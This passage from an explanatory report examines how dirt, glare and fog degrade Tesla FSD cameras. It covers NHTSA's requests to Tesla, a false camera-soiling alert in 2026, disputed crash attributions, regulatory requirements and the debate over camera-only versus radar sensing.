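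A thin film of dirt that barely affects the image on a cloudy day scatters light across it when the sun is low, so a crash recorded as a glare crash might not have happened if the glass had been clean. NHTSA has asked Tesla for video, vehicle logs and any visibility alerts from each crash, but not for the condition of the windscreen. Investigators could still check the video for a fixed smudge in the minutes before the car reached the fog or turned into the sun.

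The investigation is more useful as evidence about warnings. Software that cannot detect glare strong enough to hide the car ahead may also miss a film of water or residue, since both lower contrast without leaving a clear outline. This is an inference from optics that NHTSA has not tested.

### The measurements NHTSA requested

The July letter contains 24 numbered requests. Several would fill gaps in the published research if the answers became public. For each condition in which FSD hands control back to the driver, NHTSA wants four intervals:

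- from the moment the obscuring condition comes into view to the moment the software recognises it
- from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage
- from first detection to any alert
- from the alert to disengagement

These intervals would show which step causes the most delay. A louder alert might help a great deal if the software recognised fog in half a second but the driver took four seconds to notice a small icon. It would do little good if the software took four seconds to recognise fog and another half-second to warn the driver.

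NHTSA also requested the maximum distance at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. For two generations of the detection software, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, it requested the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and missed cases, and the threshold that triggers an alarm. It did not request detection distances through a measured amount of dirt.

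NHTSA also asked Tesla about its "FSD Degraded" message, which drivers see when the software recognises a problem. In 2024 Tesla changed the message from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA wants to know why, and whether Tesla studied how the changes affected drivers' ability to notice the message and respond. A driver looking out of the side window would miss a message on the screen but could hear a chime.

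### Tesla's reply

Little of Tesla's reply is public. Tesla asked NHTSA in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) to keep the marked parts of its first response secret permanently. It argued that these parts would help competitors by revealing how FSD works in poor visibility and how the company investigates incidents, and that hostile people could use them to smear the brand. A later response is entirely confidential, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

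Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer the July letter. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those about the details of each crash, the changes to the software, the design of the driver alerts and the steps taken to reduce false alarms.

According to NHTSA's closing summary of the preliminary evaluation, Tesla announced "direct photon counting" in April 2025 and said that it eliminates the degradation that glare causes in its cameras. In its July letter, NHTSA asks for a technical description of the method and the test results. Even if the method eliminates glare degradation, it cannot reveal anything behind opaque mud. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has written that FSD "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post saying that it struggles in fog, rain and direct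 sunlight. NHTSA has asked Tesla whether that statement matches the system's design and test performance.

### When clean cameras count as dirty

A more sensitive detector of blocked cameras raises more false alarms, as Tesla owners found in September 2026. *Tesla Full Self-Driving bug falsely flags dirty cameras, demands service* (Lambert, 2026) reports that FSD version 14.3.9, released around 12 September, displayed a message saying that residue on the inside of the windscreen needed cleaning when the glass was clean. The message often appeared in bright sun or glare.

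Lambert writes that Tesla confirmed the fault and was cancelling the service appointments that owners had booked because of it. The evidence is a screenshot of a Tesla Support message that one owner posted. Owners who had already paid for a cleaning or inspection could ask for a refund. Lambert expected version 14.3.10 to correct the fault, but its release notes were identical to those of the previous version.

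The cause is not public. Lambert suspects that Tesla raised the visibility check's sensitivity too far. The timing fits, since NHTSA was investigating missed warnings, but an unrelated programming error could produce the same message.

The alert was less than a year old. Tesla North's *Tesla Rolls Out FSD Camera Alert with Surprise Free Service* (2025) describes its introduction in version 14.1.7, with an offer of free cleaning. When the car sensed reduced visibility, a cleaning task appeared in the owner's app. Under Tesla's service manual, the technician at the service centre opens a live preview from the forward cameras and judges its clarity by eye. If no residue or dirt is visible, the technician drops the cleaning code and looks for another cause. The instruction gives no measured limit for contrast, sharpness or coverage.

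Even a rare error produces many false alerts when a car checks its cameras on every trip. If the software wrongly flags a clean windscreen on one trip in 1,000, and the errors are independent, an owner who makes two trips a day has about a 52 percent chance of at least one false alert in a year. Residue builds up slowly, so the software could wait until it has flagged the windscreen on several trips before it books a cleaning. It would have to compare trips in different light, because a commuter who drives into the sun every morning would meet the same glare each time.

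A warning that tells the driver to take over cannot wait until the next trip. It needs a different threshold from a cleaning alert, because a missed takeover warning may cause a crash within seconds, while a missed cleaning alert usually does little harm if the takeover warning works. A single false alert is, as Lambert says, an annoyance and not a danger, but owners who have seen one may ignore the next alert, which could be correct.

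### Three crashes blamed on dirty cameras

Son and colleagues, who proposed the 10 percent cleaning limit, attribute three crashes in 2018 and 2019 to dirty cameras. NHTSA's FSD investigation is not evidence for this, because it covers later crashes and other conditions.

Official findings on the best-known US crashes of those years point to other causes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path. In the same month, a Tesla steered into a barrier in Mountain View, California, and the NTSB blamed the limitations of the car's Autopilot and a distracted driver. In March 2019, another Tesla drove under a lorry that was crossing its path in Delray Beach, Florida.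 The NTSB cited the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention.

The NTSB did not name a dirty camera as the cause of any of these three crashes. Without an official finding linking a particular crash to contaminated glass, Son and colleagues' attribution should not count as evidence of harm on the road.

A photograph of a dirty lens after a crash would not be enough to show that the dirt contributed to it, because the impact itself can throw dirt onto the glass. Investigators would need the images recorded before the impact. They could then run the car's own software on those images and on a reconstruction of the same scene without the smudge, and see whether the software detects the object it had missed.

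### How cars and robotaxis clean their cameras

Tesla's robotaxis use the windscreen wipers to keep the forward cameras clear. According to *FSD v14 brings Robotaxi-style wiper function to Tesla customer cars (videos)*, a report on the fan site Tesla Oracle, the software adds extra wipes over the camera area and sprays washer fluid automatically. Owners with versions 14.1.3 and 14.1.4 reported that their cars had begun to do the same. The report contains no measurements of detection before and after a wash.

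Wipers clean only the outside of the glass. In its release notes for version 14, Tesla tells owners to take the car to a service centre if residue builds up on the inside of the glass in front of the cameras. The wipers also don't clean the side and rear cameras.

A robotaxi without a driver cannot rely on a warning, so it has to clean the camera itself, continue safely with its other sensors, or stop somewhere safe and wait for staff. Each response needs its own threshold, because washing too early wastes fluid, while stopping too early strands a passenger and may block a lane. Fleet operators have an advantage over private owners because their staff can inspect and clean every car at the depot. This helps with dirt that builds up slowly, but not with mud that splashes onto a camera after the car leaves.

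### What the rules require

Rules for automated driving mostly specify what a car must still be able to do, and the manufacturer has to work out how much dirt would stop the car from doing it. The table covers two United Nations regulations, which many countries outside the United States apply, one US rule and one international standard.

| Rule | What it covers | What it requires when sensing gets worse | Numerical limit on contamination |
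|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Automated lane keeping, where the car drives itself until it asks the driver to take over | Detect conditions that shorten the sensors' range and compensate, for example by slowing down or returning control | None |
| UN Regulation 171 | Driver assistance that steers and controls speed under constant supervision | Detect, as far as possible, when the system reaches its limits, and inform the driver | None |
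| US safety standard 127, as issued in 2024 | Automatic emergency braking | Detect malfunctions, including those caused only by a blocked sensor, and show a warning light | None |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards that arise although every part works as designed | Identify the conditions that trigger a hazard, test them and reduce the risk to an acceptable level | None |

Regulation 157 comes closest to providing a number that engineers could turn into a contamination limit. For a car with a top automated speed of 60 km/h, the sensors must have a forward detection range of at least 46 metres. The manufacturer must also provide evidence that wear and ageing will not reduce performance below the minimum during the vehicle's life. A sandblasted windscreen or scratched cover that cut this car's range to 40 metres would therefore be unacceptable, regardless of how much of the glass was damaged.

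A performance limit of this kind is safer than a limit on coverage. In the earlier example of a small fisheye camera, a 1 mm speck completely hid an area whose width was 8 percent of its distance from the camera. At 46 metres, that area is 3.7 metres across, which is wider than a lorry. Yet the speck fully hides less than 1 percent of the image, so it would meet even a 1 percent coverage limit, let alone the 10 percent limit that Son and colleagues proposed.

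The weakness of performance rules is that someone has to check them with realistic dirt. An inspector can tape over a camera and see whether the warning light comes on, but this only shows that the car recognises a completely blocked camera, which is the easiest case. A system could pass that test and still miss a film of shellac like the one that stopped Stowe and colleagues' camera from detecting a car at any distance.

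ISO 21448 leaves even more decisions to the manufacturer. For mud on a camera, engineers would estimate how often it happens, find out which objects the software then misses, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Two companies could follow this process and choose very different limits. This is reasonable where their cameras and detectors differ, but outsiders can judge the limits only if the companies publish their test results.

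In the FSD case, NHTSA also has no percentage to apply. It has to decide whether the system's failure to recognise poor visibility and warn drivers in time is a safety defect. In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla whether it intends to file a recall for each relevant software change and, if not, on what technical or legal grounds.

### Are cameras enough when they can be blocked?

Critics of camera-only driving argue that a car should not depend on one kind of sensor that glare or dirt can disable. The FSD crashes give this argument some weight, since the software that should have detected the failing cameras had only those cameras' images to work from. If a radar tracks a vehicle where the camera shows nothing, the mismatch is an independent sign that something is wrong. In tests of sensor fusion, clean lidar also made up for most of the detection lost to soiled cameras.

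NHTSA's letter refers to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers it particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system and has asked for all related emails, test records and technical reports. The document's contents are not public, so it is unknown whether it deals with blocked cameras. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Electrek, adds that Musk once conceded in private messages that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, though he maintained at the time that no satisfactory radar was available.

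Musk has since argued publicly that extra sensors can make a car less safe, because the software must choose which to rely on when they disagree. The choice is difficult because an obstacle that appears on radar but not on camera may be a car hidden by mud on the lens or only a metal sign above the road. Braking every time would cause false stops. Reliable detection of soiling would make the disagreement easier to resolve, since a soiled camera is a good reason to give the radar more weight in that direction.

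Extra sensors can get dirty too. A radar in the bumper may collect more dirt than a forward camera behind the wiped part of the windscreen, and radar cannot read traffic lights.

A camera-only car could still be safe with a blocked camera if it recognised the problem early and slowed down, handed over or stopped, but it would be able to drive itself less often than a car with other sensors to fall back on. NHTSA's evidence suggests that FSD did not reliably recognise the problem early and respond in glare, fog and dust, but it does not establish that radar would have prevented the nine crashes. In the fatal crash, the car hit a pedestrian, and pedestrians reflect much less radar energy than vehicles. A direct test would be to drive the same car towards vehicles and pedestrians with a measured film on the windscreen, with radar on and then off, and record which objects it missed and how early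 it warned the driver.
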